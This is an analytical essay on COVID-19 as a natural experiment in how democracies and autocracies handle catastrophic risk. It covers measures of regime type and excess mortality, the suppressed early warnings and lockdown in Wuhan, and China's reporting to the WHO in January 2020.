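# COVID-19 as a test of how democracies and autocracies manage catastrophic risk

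## The comparison and how it is measured

A new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019 and spread to almost every country within a few months. By the end of 2021, governments had reported 5.42 million deaths from COVID-19. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) put the full toll by then at 14.83 million. They produced the estimate for the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations. Because so many governments faced the same virus, political scientists use the pandemic to study whether democracies or autocracies cope better with a fast-moving catastrophe. The question also matters for future dangers, including those from advanced artificial intelligence, where governments may again have little time to act.

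A democracy is a state whose rulers can lose power in free elections and are constrained by courts, a legislature and a free press. An autocracy is a state whose rulers cannot lose power in free elections and face only weak legal limits. Hybrid regimes mix the two, for example by holding real but unfair elections. Regime type, meaning how rulers gain and keep power, is distinct from state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions through competent and impartial officials. Autocracies vary widely in state capacity, from China, which has a great deal, to Burundi, which has very little.

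### One virus, many governments

In a natural experiment, events outside a researcher's control expose many subjects to the same shock, so differences in what follows may reveal differences between the subjects. *Political Institutions and Policy Responses During a Crisis* (Chiplunkar and Das, 2020) explains why most disasters make poor natural experiments. An earthquake strikes only a few countries. After a nuclear accident, governments reasonably disagree about whether to close reactors or tighten safety rules. Famines and ethnic conflicts are more common where political institutions are weak, so the institutions being compared help to cause the crisis.

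COVID-19 made governments easier to compare because it reached most countries within a few months. Fewer than five countries had confirmed a case by 15 January 2020. By 11 March, when the WHO declared a pandemic, 93 of the 152 countries in Chiplunkar and Das's data had confirmed one, and by early April almost all of them had. Medical experts also broadly agreed that governments should test, trace contacts and keep people apart. In April, The Washington Times (2020) reported that scholars of comparative government were calling it a once-in-a-lifetime experiment.

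The virus reached countries at different times, however, which complicates the comparison. The same figures show that 59 of the 152 countries had no confirmed case when the WHO made its declaration, and their governments had weeks to watch what happened elsewhere. As Fenner (2020) pointed out in *State, Regime, Government, and Society in COVID-19 Response*, China, Iran and Italy had the bad luck to be hit first. Comparing Italy with a country that the virus reached a month later partly measures how much warning each had.

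Countries also differed in what they had learned from earlier epidemics. Kleinfeld (2020) writes in *Do Authoritarian or Democratic Countries Handle Pandemics Better?* that Taiwan, South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore had all drawn lessons from SARS, a related coronavirus that spread in 2003. They developed tests quickly and had emergency laws that let officials track infected people. Canada, which had the one major SARS outbreak outside Asia, prepared in a similar way. Chiplunkar and Das therefore seem to have been wrong to assume that no political leadership was prepared for such a pandemic, which was their reason for ignoring learning from past shocks. The places that learned from SARS differ widely in how they choose their rulers, so a study that ignores SARS could easily credit a regime for preparation that came from that experience.

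Wealth, age and geography also complicate the comparison. Democracies tend to be richer, more urban and more open to travel and trade, and Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, note that this may have sped up early transmission for reasons unrelated to government. Such factors are called confounders, meaning that they affect both regime type and deaths and so can create a false link between them. Age matters because the disease killed old people far more often than young ones. Islands such as New Zealand and Taiwan could control arrivals more easily than a country in the middle of Europe. Researchers can adjust for some of these differences but not all, because there are fewer than 200 countries and they differ in a great many ways.

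### The debate in 2020

Kleinfeld, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published her essay on 31 March 2020, when China had begun to close its temporary hospitals and Spanish officials were using an ice rink as a morgue. The Chinese government presented its lockdown as proof of what high-tech authoritarian rule could do, and said that it had bought the world time. President Donald Trump's administration blamed Chinese authoritarianism and censorship for early delays that let a containable virus escape. The two accounts are compatible, since the American one is about January and the Chinese one is about what came after, but each government used its own account to praise or condemn a whole political system.

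Kleinfeld found no strong correlation between regime type and success. Among the countries she counted as authoritarian, Singapore had done well and Iran badly. Among democracies, South Korea and Taiwan had done well, and Italy and the United States badly. She gave more weight to experience of SARS, the legitimacy of the government and state capability. Hong Kong's government tried much the same strategy as its neighbours, but nearly 60 percent of the population distrusted it, and it faced striking nurses and violent opposition to quarantine. In Lombardy, the centre of Italy's outbreak, movement continued at about 40 percent of normal levels even as police charged tens of thousands of people with breaking the lockdown. Her evidence on trust is weaker for China, which came first in the surveys she used, because people have good reason to tell pollsters that they trust a government that punishes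 critics.

She also doubted that anyone could classify the measures themselves as authoritarian or democratic. Two democracies, Italy and India, ordered lockdowns for 60 million and 1.3 billion people after newspapers had described the closure of Hubei, the province around Wuhan, as a product of authoritarianism. South Korea, also a democracy, traced infected people by combining credit card records, camera footage and phone locations, a method that many Westerners would have thought more typical of China.

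Others were reaching similar conclusions. Two weeks earlier, Fenner had sorted the early cases by regime type, state capacity, leadership and public cooperation, and found the best outcomes in high-capacity states, both democratic and autocratic. The American Interest's *COVID-19 and the Regime Type Fallacy* (2020) instead proposed a typology of six factors, with trust in government prominent. All of these writers had only a few weeks of official figures, and Kleinfeld noted that the disease had not yet ravaged developing countries, so their essays are better read as hypotheses than as findings.

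### What theory predicts

The case for autocracies is that they can act faster and use more coercion. Democracies have more veto players, which are people or bodies that must agree to a new policy, such as a second chamber or a coalition partner. Autocrats can also confine people or close shops without fearing a court or the next election. This could matter a great deal early in an epidemic, because if cases double every three days, a ten-day delay multiplies them about tenfold.

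Knutsen and Kolvani give two arguments against this. First, voters can punish a leader who fails to protect their lives, so elections give even an indifferent politician a reason to act. Second, COVID-19 was a complicated problem, and nobody knew the best policy at the start. Where journalists, scientists and opposition parties can speak freely, a government hears about its mistakes sooner and finds it harder to persist in them. A democracy might therefore start late but choose better measures, and change course faster when the evidence changes.

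Stasavage's *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* (2020) combines the two views and traces them back a thousand years. When drought ruined the rice crop in the Yangtze valley in 1012, the Chinese emperor Zhenzong sent 30,000 bushels of drought-resistant seed and officials to teach farmers how to grow it. During a famine in 862, the emperor Yizong had kept requisitioning food from the starving provinces for his armies. England's Edward II could not conceal the great famine that began in 1315, but he could do little about it because he had to bargain with barons and a parliament. In this theory, a capable autocracy can act quickly or suppress the problem, while a democracy finds it hard to do either. Three famines are too few to test the theory, and the English one is a doubtful example. Medieval kings had only a few dozen officials under their direct command, so Edward's trouble may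 have come more from a weak state than from shared power.

Much then depends on whether hidden warnings or slow decisions cause the more harmful delay, and theory alone cannot settle that. Theory gives a clearer prediction about how honestly governments report deaths. Every government would like its death toll to look low, but Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, argue that autocrats have more opportunity to understate theirs because they control health agencies and can silence reporters who might notice.

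### Scoring regimes

To compare more than a handful of countries, researchers need to turn regime type into a number. The most widely used source is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts and covers 202 countries and territories, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026). The experts answer narrow questions on fixed scales, and a statistical model combines their answers into indices from 0 to 1.

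Studies that use V-Dem data also differ in which index they choose. The Polyarchy index covers elections, the right to vote, freedom of association and freedom of expression. In Knutsen and Kolvani's sample, 2019 scores ranged from 0.02 for Saudi Arabia to 0.91 for Denmark. The liberal democracy index adds individual rights and legal limits on rulers. Neumayer and Plümper used the liberal index. Knutsen and Kolvani avoided it because they wanted to separate democracy from state capacity, which overlaps with one of the index's components, how well a state enforces the rule of law. They also used scores from before the pandemic, since emergency measures can lower a country's score.

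The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the research division of the company that publishes *The Economist*, scores countries from 0 to 10 on how democratic they are. According to Our World in Data's *Democracy Index* page, the score combines ratings for elections and pluralism, civil liberties, the functioning of government, political participation, and political culture. The score places each country in one of four classes, from full democracy to authoritarian regime, and for 2025 the EIU rated 61 of 167 countries and territories as authoritarian. The rating for the functioning of government covers corruption and the civil service's ability to implement policy, so two countries with equally free elections can get different scores because one has better officials. If the country with the higher score also loses fewer people to a virus, the index cannot show whether elections or officials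 made the difference.

The older Polity project uses a scale from −10 to 10 and focuses on how chief executives come to office and what constrains them. The choice of index can affect results. When Neumayer and Plümper replaced the V-Dem score with Polity's, one of their findings lost statistical significance in the larger of their two samples.

### Counting the dead

Official COVID-19 deaths are those a government attributes to the disease, and governments have used very different rules. Some counted only people who had tested positive before they died, which misses many deaths where tests are scarce. Some left out deaths outside hospitals, or deaths more than three or four weeks after a positive test. A low official figure can come from good policy, a shortage of tests, a narrow definition or deliberate underreporting.

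Researchers get around this by counting deaths from every cause and comparing the total with what they would have expected without a pandemic:

- Excess mortality = actual deaths − expected deaths
- P-score = 100 × excess mortality ÷ expected deaths
- Reporting gap = excess mortality − official COVID-19 deaths

Peru was one of the countries hit hardest by COVID-19. *Mortality risk during the COVID-19 pandemic is shaped by human development* (Nenoff, Habershon and colleagues, 2026) gives it a P-score of 91 for 2020, meaning that 91 percent more people died than would have in an ordinary year. In 2021 the score was 103, so deaths were slightly more than double the expected number.

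Published P-scores are not always comparable. *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Karlinsky and Kobak, 2021) reports 153 percent for Peru because it divides about sixteen months of excess deaths by one year of expected deaths.

Dividing excess deaths by expected deaths, rather than by population, partly adjusts for age. Germany and Iran each had about 83 million people in 2019, but Germany's population is much older, and nearly 2.5 times as many people died there in a normal year. If each country had 100,000 excess deaths, their rates per head would be the same, but Iran's P-score would be almost 2.5 times Germany's. The choice of denominator can also change which of two countries ranks worse. In Karlinsky and Kobak's figures for mid-2021, Bulgaria had more excess deaths per 100,000 people than Ecuador (460 against 350) but a much lower P-score (29 percent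 against 80).

A large gap between excess deaths and the official toll can result from a lack of tests rather than deceit, as it did in Peru. Until early June 2021, Peru generally counted only people who had tested positive, and its official toll was 69,342. Excess deaths were around 190,000, some 120,000 higher. When the government widened its definition, the official toll rose to 180,764 and most of the gap disappeared.

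The gap between excess mortality and the official COVID-19 toll also has causes other than uncounted COVID-19 deaths. Excess mortality includes people who died because hospitals were full or because they were afraid to go to one, and it falls when lockdowns suppress influenza. In Belgium, which counted COVID-19 deaths generously, the gap was negative, with an official toll of 25,000 and excess mortality of only 16,000. Neumayer and Plümper try to adjust for these influences before they interpret the remaining gap.

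### Baselines and missing records

The number of people who would have died without the pandemic has to be estimated. The simplest estimate is the average number of deaths over the previous few years, but this overstates excess deaths in an ageing country, where deaths rise every year anyway. Karlinsky and Kobak instead fitted a trend and a seasonal pattern to deaths from 2015 to 2019 and extended them forward.

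Small decisions like these can change the result a lot. The WHO first estimated 195,000 excess deaths for Germany in 2020 and 2021. Its statisticians had scaled up the German figures for 2016 to 2018 to correct for supposedly incomplete records, which made 2019 look like a dip. Their flexible curve followed the dip downwards, which lowered the number of deaths expected in 2020 and 2021. The estimate fell to 122,000 with unadjusted data and a straight line. For Italy, the models in *Assessing COVID-19-Related Excess Mortality Using Multiple Approaches* gave between 164,000 and 193,000 excess deaths, while the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, had estimated 259,000.

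Estimates of excess deaths agree more on how countries rank than on the totals, at least where records are good. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) compared estimates from the WHO, *The Economist*, the IHME, and Karlinsky and Kobak. The IHME's were usually the highest, but all four ranked countries in nearly the same order. Adjusting fully for age also changed the order little. However, the 32 countries in the sample are mostly European or wealthy, where records are least in doubt.

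Elsewhere the records often do not exist. The WHO had monthly national death counts for only 100 countries, 52 percent of its members, including 51 of 53 in its European region and 6 of 47 in its African region. For India, it had data from 17 of 36 states and territories, which it scaled up to a national estimate of 4.74 million excess deaths, with a plausible range of 3.31 to 6.45 million. Where it had no usable death records, it predicted excess deaths from other information, such as official COVID-19 deaths, the share of tests that came back positive, the strictness of containment and whether the country was rich. The IHME had data for only 74 countries and territories and predicted the rest, according to *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*.

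These predictions are a particular problem for comparing regimes. If a government hides COVID-19 deaths and publishes no total for all causes, the WHO's model uses the false official figure as an input and predicts too few excess deaths. The reporting gap then comes out too small, which makes the governments that hide the most deaths look more honest than they are. Leaving such countries out would also skew the comparison, because poor countries are more often autocratic and less often have good records. Neumayer and Plümper ran their analysis on the 93 countries whose death records the WHO could use, and again on 158 countries, including those with predicted figures.

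## Wuhan: suppressed warnings and the first lockdown

Few governments had prepared more deliberately for a new coronavirus than China's. After SARS, it built an online network for hospitals to report infectious diseases within hours, directly to the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) in Beijing. In the spring of 2019, China CDC's director, Gao Fu, said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again. *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang, 2026) describes a national exercise that July that rehearsed the arrival of a novel coronavirus from abroad. Hubei's officials ran a similar exercise before Wuhan hosted the Military World Games that autumn. But Wuhan's hospitals and officials did not use the reporting network for the first cases of the new virus.

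### From the first cluster to the lockdown

On 27 December 2019 Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a Wuhan hospital, reported three patients with an unexplained pneumonia, and the hospital informed the local disease control centre. Two days later the hospital had four more. Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, explains in Peaple's interview *Dali Yang* (2024) that the first three came from one family with no link to the Huanan Seafood Market, where most other known patients had worked or spent time. On 30 December the city's health commission issued two urgent notices about the illness. Gao learned of the outbreak from social media that day.

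Also on 30 December, Li Wenliang, a 34-year-old eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, warned colleagues on the messaging service WeChat about a SARS-like illness from the market. On 2 January national television reported that eight doctors had been punished for spreading rumours. The next day Li signed a police letter acknowledging that his message had been "illegal" (reproduced in China Media Project, *Reclaiming Doctor Li*, 2020). He later caught the virus, and his death on 7 February set off an enormous public outcry.

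The government sent investigators to Wuhan within hours. On 19 March they called the letter inappropriate, and the police withdrew it and apologised, according to Sixth Tone's *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower* (2020). The investigators also accused "hostile forces" of turning Li, a Communist Party member, into an anti-system hero. They admitted a mistake by one police station but rejected any wider criticism of the system.

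Wuhan's officials did respond to the outbreak, deciding on 31 December to close the market. By then they had access to genetic sequences from laboratories in three cities, although China did not give the WHO a sequence until 12 January. But they assumed that people were catching the virus from animals at the market, so they counted only people linked to the market as suspected cases. Some leading experts feared that a broader definition would require too many tests during flu season. Hospitals kept seeing patients with the same symptoms who had never been near the market. The definition excluded these patients, who were the best evidence that the virus was spreading between people.

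From 5 to 17 January, China CDC registered no new cases from local officials, although hundreds of patients were appearing in hospitals across the country. The Associated Press found this from internal bulletins, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020). Hubei held its two biggest political meetings of the year in Wuhan during the same period. The city's health commission was still telling the public that it had no evidence of human-to-human spread and that no medical worker had caught the disease. *What Caused the Outbreak of COVID-19 in China* cites a model's estimate of 1,723 actual cases by 12 January, when the official count was 41.

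A case in Thailand on 13 January finally alarmed officials in Beijing. The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, which oversees China CDC, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. Ma called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS, said that human-to-human transmission was possible and told every locality to prepare for a pandemic. On 15 January China CDC internally raised its emergency level to the highest. The same day, the head of its emergency centre told state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low.

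Wuhan went on to host a banquet for tens of thousands of people, and millions began travelling through the city for the Lunar New Year. On 20 January President Xi Jinping spoke publicly about the virus for the first time, and Zhong Nanshan, a leading epidemiologist, said on national television that it spread from person to person. The Associated Press estimated that more than 3,000 people had caught it during the six days of official silence. Wuhan locked down on 23 January.

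### Why officials waited

Local officials in China depend on their superiors rather than voters for their careers. *Wuhan*, Cheng's (2026) review of Yang's book of the same name, describes rigid evaluations that penalise officials when something goes wrong while they are in charge. Officials therefore have a reason to delay reporting an outbreak, since reporting it brings an immediate penalty and the problem may go away if they wait.

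In Wuhan, almost everyone who could have passed on the warning had a reason to wait. The city government wanted to build on the success of the Military World Games and attract business. Hospitals did not want people to know that their doctors were falling ill. The annual political meetings, when local media fill their front pages with achievements, were approaching. Yang told Peaple that nobody needed to issue an explicit order, because officials understood what was expected of them at that time of year.

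The reporting network was supposed to bypass local officials, but the organisations around it still answered to them. Every province, city and district has its own disease control centre, which reports to the local health commission and not to China CDC. Political scientists call this fragmented authoritarianism. The leadership in Beijing is very powerful, but local governments hold much of the everyday authority and control what information reaches Beijing.

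Officials also needed permission to speak. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, told state media in late January that he could disclose information "only after being authorized". Under Xi, the party had issued rules requiring local authorities to refer major cases to their superiors for a decision. Such rules would tend to make officials wait for orders, and Xi later complained that officials at every level always needed him to make the decision.

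The local incentives do not explain the silence between 14 and 20 January, when the national leadership knew of the danger. A memo of Ma's teleconference stressed social stability in the run-up to the national political meetings in March. Daniel Mattingly, a scholar of Chinese politics at Yale, guessed that the leaders wanted to see what happened before upsetting anyone. In *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, Huang sees the same pattern of cover-up and inaction as during SARS, but with local leaders playing a larger part. That larger local role fits the first two weeks of January better than the third.

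In February 2020 Xi acknowledged that some localities had responded with confusion, and called for better laws and a more unified command. China did not finish revising its main infectious disease law until 2025. Yang argues that these technical repairs drew attention away from the political incentives that had kept a well-equipped system from working.

### How much uncertainty explains

The political scientist Wang Shaoguang offers a rival account, in which officials were slow mainly because nobody yet understood the disease. In *深度不确定条件下的决策* ("Decision-making under deep uncertainty"), an essay written in May 2020, he argues that officials faced unknown unknowns. At first they did not know whether the virus was new, how easily it spread or how often it killed, and even the doctors who raised the alarm mistook it for SARS. Wang argues that nobody could have concealed the truth while it was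 still unclear.

Wang's best evidence comes from earlier outbreaks. British doctors found a case of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2012, and nearly five months later the WHO still could not say whether it spread steadily between people. It turned out to spread poorly, so a government that had shut down a city over it would have looked foolish. In 2009 critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger of H1N1 influenza. By comparison, Chinese scientists identified the new coronavirus about ten days after Wuhan's first reports and confirmed human-to-human spread by 20 January.

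Some of the specialists involved partly agree. Caixin Global's *China Disease Control Official Says Wuhan May Have Hesitated on Virus Response* (2020) reports that Zeng Guang, China CDC's chief epidemiologist, blamed the delay mainly on a lack of scientific understanding in Wuhan, though he did not rule out hesitation by the government. Ray Yip, who once headed the American CDC's office in China, told the Associated Press that waiting until 20 January was "not an unreasonable delay". Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong, warned that a premature alarm can damage the credibility health officials need later.

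Uncertainty explains the fixation on the market. SARS had jumped to humans from animals, many of the first known patients had links to the market, and scientists in a democracy could have made the same mistake. Uncertainty also explains why nobody locked down Wuhan in the first days of January. But it does not explain why police punished doctors for warning their colleagues, or why a senior official reassured television viewers instead of acknowledging the uncertainty while the agency was preparing for an emergency.

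The silence also caused some of the uncertainty. The experts Beijing sent to Wuhan relied on local colleagues for information and looked mainly for severe cases with a link to the market. More than half a dozen doctors and nurses fell ill during the second team's visit, but the team found no clear sign of human-to-human spread. In Shenzhen, hundreds of miles away, the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung confirmed on 12 January that six members of one family had the virus. Yuen said he had informed CDC branches at every level, but the national figures did not change. The Associated Press could not determine whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them, so nobody can say exactly how many days of delay each group caused.

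Wang's argument about false alarms is also a stronger objection to an early lockdown than to an early warning. Yang thinks that people in China, who remembered SARS, would have put on masks and taken other precautions if officials had merely mentioned a SARS-like virus. Those precautions would have done little harm if the virus had turned out not to be dangerous.

### What earlier action might have achieved

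Shengjie Lai and colleagues at the University of Southampton estimated the effect of the delay in a study that *Nature* published in 2020. They used mobile phone data to track movement within and between 340 Chinese cities, and case records to see how quickly doctors found infected people. They put these data into a standard epidemic model, in which people move from susceptible to exposed, then infectious, then removed. The team then changed the dates on which the full set of measures, including travel bans, case isolation and social distancing, took effect in the model.

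If the measures had started one week earlier, China would have had 66 percent fewer cases by the end of February, according to the University of Southampton's *Early and combined interventions crucial in tackling Covid-19 spread in China* (2020). Starting two weeks earlier would have cut cases by 86 percent, and three weeks earlier by 95 percent. Delays of one, two and three weeks would have multiplied cases by 3, 7 and 18.

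Three weeks before the lockdown was 2 January, when officials knew of only a few dozen patients. Even Yang, a severe critic of the response, accepts that no government could have closed a city of more than 10 million people straight away. One week before the lockdown was 16 January, two days after Ma's teleconference, so the 66 percent figure is a better guide to the harm done by the final period of silence. That estimate still assumes that the government would have imposed every measure at once, which is far more than issuing a public warning.

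The model also assumes that people infect nobody else once doctors have detected them, which probably overstates the benefit of finding cases. Lai's team estimated that China had 114,325 cases by the end of February, which would mean that doctors had found more than half of them. Reviewers at the Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium, in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, thought the true number might be considerably higher. Even a 95 percent cut would still have left about 5,700 cases, enough to start outbreaks elsewhere. So although the study shows that a few days made a great difference inside China, it cannot establish that earlier action would have prevented the pandemic.

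### The lockdown and its results

On 23 January Wuhan's government suspended transport within and out of the city and closed almost all nonessential businesses. The authorities soon locked down tens of millions of people with almost no notice. Wuhan's lockdown lasted 76 days. Yang, in *Wuhan*, divides it into two phases, the first for adding medical resources and the second for confining people to their homes.

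Each part of the response dealt with a weakness in the others. Stopping trains and cars slowed the spread to other cities but did nothing for people already infected in Wuhan, who overwhelmed its hospitals. Builders began a new hospital on 24 January, due to open on 3 February. People isolating at home could still infect their families, so the city opened temporary hospitals for everyone who tested positive, including those with mild symptoms. Neighbourhood committees, the lowest tier of urban administration, guarded the entrances to housing compounds, checked temperatures and helped deliver food. The city could hardly have kept millions of people at home for weeks without them.

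The travel ban came too late to keep the virus in Wuhan. It delayed the virus's arrival elsewhere by several days, which gave more than 130 cities time to prepare, according to Oxford Martin School's *China’s control measures may have prevented 700,000 COVID-19 cases*. Cities that used the time to ban gatherings, close entertainment venues and stop public transport reported 33 percent fewer cases in the first week of their outbreaks than those that did not. Lai's team found that detecting and isolating cases, together with social distancing, did far more to limit infections than travel bans. They estimated that without any of these measures China would have had 67 times as many cases by the end of February, or more than seven million. The Oxford estimate of 700,000 cases prevented is much lower, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but both estimates are large.

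Death registers provide a check that does not depend on testing. *Excess mortality in Wuhan city and other parts of China* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined registers covering more than 300 million people for January to March 2020. Mortality in three Wuhan districts was 56 percent higher than predicted, with a margin of error from 33 to 87 percent. It was about as predicted in the rest of Hubei and 6 percent lower outside the province, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Outside Hubei, pneumonia deaths fell by almost half and road deaths by 23 percent, probably because people were staying at home. The lockdown also had harmful effects, with suicides in Hubei outside Wuhan 62 percent higher than predicted.

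The registers also show that Wuhan's official toll was too low. On 17 April the city added 1,290 deaths after comparing records from hospitals, death registries and funeral services, which raised the total by half to 3,869. Liu and colleagues counted 5,954 more deaths in Wuhan from all causes than in the same months of 2019. They attributed about 4,500 of these to COVID-19, including many people who had died of pneumonia before tests were widely available. Most of the others died of conditions such as heart disease and diabetes, often outside hospital, which suggests they could not get treatment or were afraid to seek it.

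Most of the researchers on that study worked for China's disease control centres, and outsiders have reached higher figures. Knutsen and Kolvani cite estimates of up to three times the official toll, and still higher ones based on crematorium activity in Wuhan. *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* (Yao Li, 2025) reports a model that put the city's true toll at up to 20 times the official one. That would mean tens of thousands of COVID-19 deaths, but the registers record 24,182 deaths from all causes in those three months, so the model can be right only if the registers missed most of the victims. A toll somewhat above the official one is much more plausible. Even if Wuhan had several times as many deaths, the finding that the first wave barely affected the rest of the country would still hold, unless the registers elsewhere were also badly wrong.

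The hierarchy that delayed the warning also made the lockdown possible, because officials who would not report an outbreak without permission were ready to confine millions of people when Beijing told them to. Wuhan had reported no new cases for almost two weeks, but within days of Ma's teleconference it reported 4 cases on 17 January, 17 the next day and 136 the day after. Part of the jump came from the test kits and looser criteria that Beijing had just sent out, but officials in Wuhan had waited for those too.

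## What China told the World Health Organization

While officials in Wuhan waited for permission to report, the government in Beijing had its own reporting duties under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules under which states tell the WHO about health emergencies. The WHO had struggled to get information out of China during SARS, and two years later governments agreed on the version of the rules that applied in 2020. That version set deadlines in hours but gave the WHO almost no means of enforcing them.

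### The duties and their limits

Four duties in the WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) mattered most in January 2020:

- Notification (Article 6 and Annex 1): national officials must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. If the event may be an international emergency, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it.
- Continued reporting (Article 6): after notifying, a government must keep sending "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information, where possible including laboratory results and the numbers of cases and deaths.
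- Unusual events (Article 7): a government with evidence of an unexpected event that may be an international emergency must share all relevant information, whatever the cause.
- Verification (Article 10): when the WHO asks about reports it has received from elsewhere, a government must reply within 24 hours and share what information it has.

The 24-hour deadline for notification runs from the government's own assessment, so a government can delay the deadline by waiting to decide whether an outbreak is serious.

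If a government refuses to cooperate, Article 10 lets the WHO pass on what it knows to other countries. Under Article 13, the WHO can offer to send experts, but it needs the government's invitation. Article 56 sends disputes between countries to negotiation, and to arbitration only if the countries have agreed to it. No article lets the WHO inspect a country uninvited or punish one that breaks the rules.

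### The first requests

The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 in three ways, none of which was a notification from China's national government. Its Beijing office saw a public bulletin from Wuhan's health commission, its monitoring system picked up a translated news story, and Taiwan's disease control agency wrote to ask about the same press reports. *COVID-19* (2021) gives this chronology. It is the main report of The Independent Panel, a review body that the WHO created in 2020 at its member states' request.

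The WHO's regional office asked China for information on 1 January and sent a formal request under Article 10 on 3 January. Chinese officials briefed the WHO on 44 cases that day, which was either a day late or on time, depending on which request set the deadline. China also had a separate deadline for notifying the WHO. If that period began on 30 December, when China CDC's director learned of the outbreak, China had until 2 January to assess the outbreak and notify the WHO, a day before the briefing. China's breach was therefore short, and the case against it rests much more on what it withheld over the next three weeks.

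### The genome

Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus quickly. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had the full genetic sequence by 2 January, China CDC by 3 January and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences just after midnight on 5 January, according to the Associated Press' *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020). Other countries needed the sequence to build tests and recognise the virus in their own patients. But on 3 January the National Health Commission secretly forbade laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission, and told them to destroy their samples or hand them to designated institutes.

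Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, also sequenced the virus on 5 January. His centre warned the commission that the virus resembled SARS and probably spread through the respiratory tract, and recommended precautions in public places. The same day, the WHO, relying on preliminary information from China, said there was no evidence of significant spread between people.

Zhang's team published its sequence on 11 January. The three government laboratories released theirs the next day, and health authorities temporarily closed Zhang's laboratory. In Bangkok, the scientist Supaporn Wacharapluesadee had found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan and partly sequenced it by 9 January, but had nothing to compare it with until Zhang's team published. About 600 people caught the virus during the week the government laboratories held back their sequences, roughly tripling the number infected.

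The commission said it had given four laboratories the same task to make sure the result was accurate. This was a reasonable precaution, since some Chinese scientists had wrongly blamed SARS on chlamydia in 2003. But it does not explain the last week of the delay, when three laboratories already had full sequences. Scientists familiar with China CDC said another reason was that its researchers wanted to publish their papers first. Scientists in democracies also compete for credit, but a democratic government would have found it harder to silence every laboratory in the country, or to close one that disobeyed.

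Chinese authorities repeatedly released information just after somebody else had. Wuhan's health commission issued its first public bulletin hours after a business website reported on its leaked internal notice. State media announced the new coronavirus only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it on 8 January, and the government released its sequences a day after Zhang released his. A freer press and more independent laboratories would probably have forced these disclosures sooner.

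### Private complaints and public praise

The Associated Press obtained recordings of internal WHO meetings that show how little information China was sharing. Gauden Galea, the WHO's representative in China, told colleagues that "they're giving it to us 15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. Michael Ryan, its head of emergencies, complained that two to three weeks into the event the WHO had no laboratory diagnosis, no breakdown of patients by age or sex and no graph of cases over time. Ryan nevertheless thought that China was supplying the legal minimum. It seems China was supplying less than that, because Article 6 of the International Health Regulations lists laboratory results among the things a government should share where possible, and China had them.

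Ryan also said that "this would not happen in Congo", probably thinking of the Ebola outbreak that began there in 2018. Congo was also an authoritarian state, so autocracy alone cannot explain what China did. A poor government that needs foreign doctors and money has more reason to share its data than a powerful one that doesn't need them.

In public, the WHO thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately" and praised its transparency. The recordings suggest that officials hoped flattery would produce more data and feared losing access or getting Chinese scientists into trouble. They could have rebuked China publicly, as the WHO had rebuked Tanzania in September 2019 for withholding details of a suspected Ebola outbreak, and Ryan argued that the WHO had to be consistent. Ali Mokdad of the IHME thought faster action by China and the WHO would have saved many lives, but that confronting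 China might have left the WHO with no information at all.

The praise helped mislead other governments. In mid-January Maria Van Kerkhove, a WHO epidemiologist, told reporters that limited spread between people was possible. Hours later the WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of it.

WHO staff first visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January. They heard about more than a dozen infected doctors and nurses but did not see data showing how the cases were connected. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, flew to Beijing on 28 January and got China's agreement to admit an international team. The joint mission of Chinese and foreign experts ran from 16 to 24 February, more than six weeks after the WHO's first request. It concluded that China's lockdown had rapidly reduced transmission.

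### The emergency declaration

The highest level of alert under the IHR is a "public health emergency of international concern". The director-general decides whether to declare one after consulting the affected state and a committee of experts. The committee met on 22 and 23 January and was split, and Tedros did not declare an emergency. When he declared one on 30 January, there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

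An outbreak must meet at least two of four criteria to count as a potential emergency: serious impact, an unusual or unexpected event, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. The Independent Panel thought Wuhan's outbreak probably justified declaring an emergency by 22 January. It also thought the WHO could have told governments to assume the virus was spreading between people until somebody showed otherwise. Instead, the WHO followed its usual practice of basing its advice on the balance of existing evidence, which is slow when the affected state controls most of that evidence.

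The Independent Panel's *Second report on progress* (2021) was more direct about China than the main report, published four months later. It concluded that local and national health authorities could have acted more forcefully in January 2020. The Panel could not work out why the WHO's committee had not met before the third week of that month. The main report praised Wuhan's doctors and put more of the blame on the rules, which it called conservative and a constraint on rapid action. The Panel had said it did not intend to assign blame, so the main report's milder language does not clear China of withholding information.

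Both reports criticised other governments heavily. When Tedros declared the emergency, the expert committee said that countries could still stop the virus if they found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts. Most governments waited until March to act, and the Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Governments waited partly because they underestimated the threat and partly because waiting seemed cheaper than acting while the danger was uncertain.

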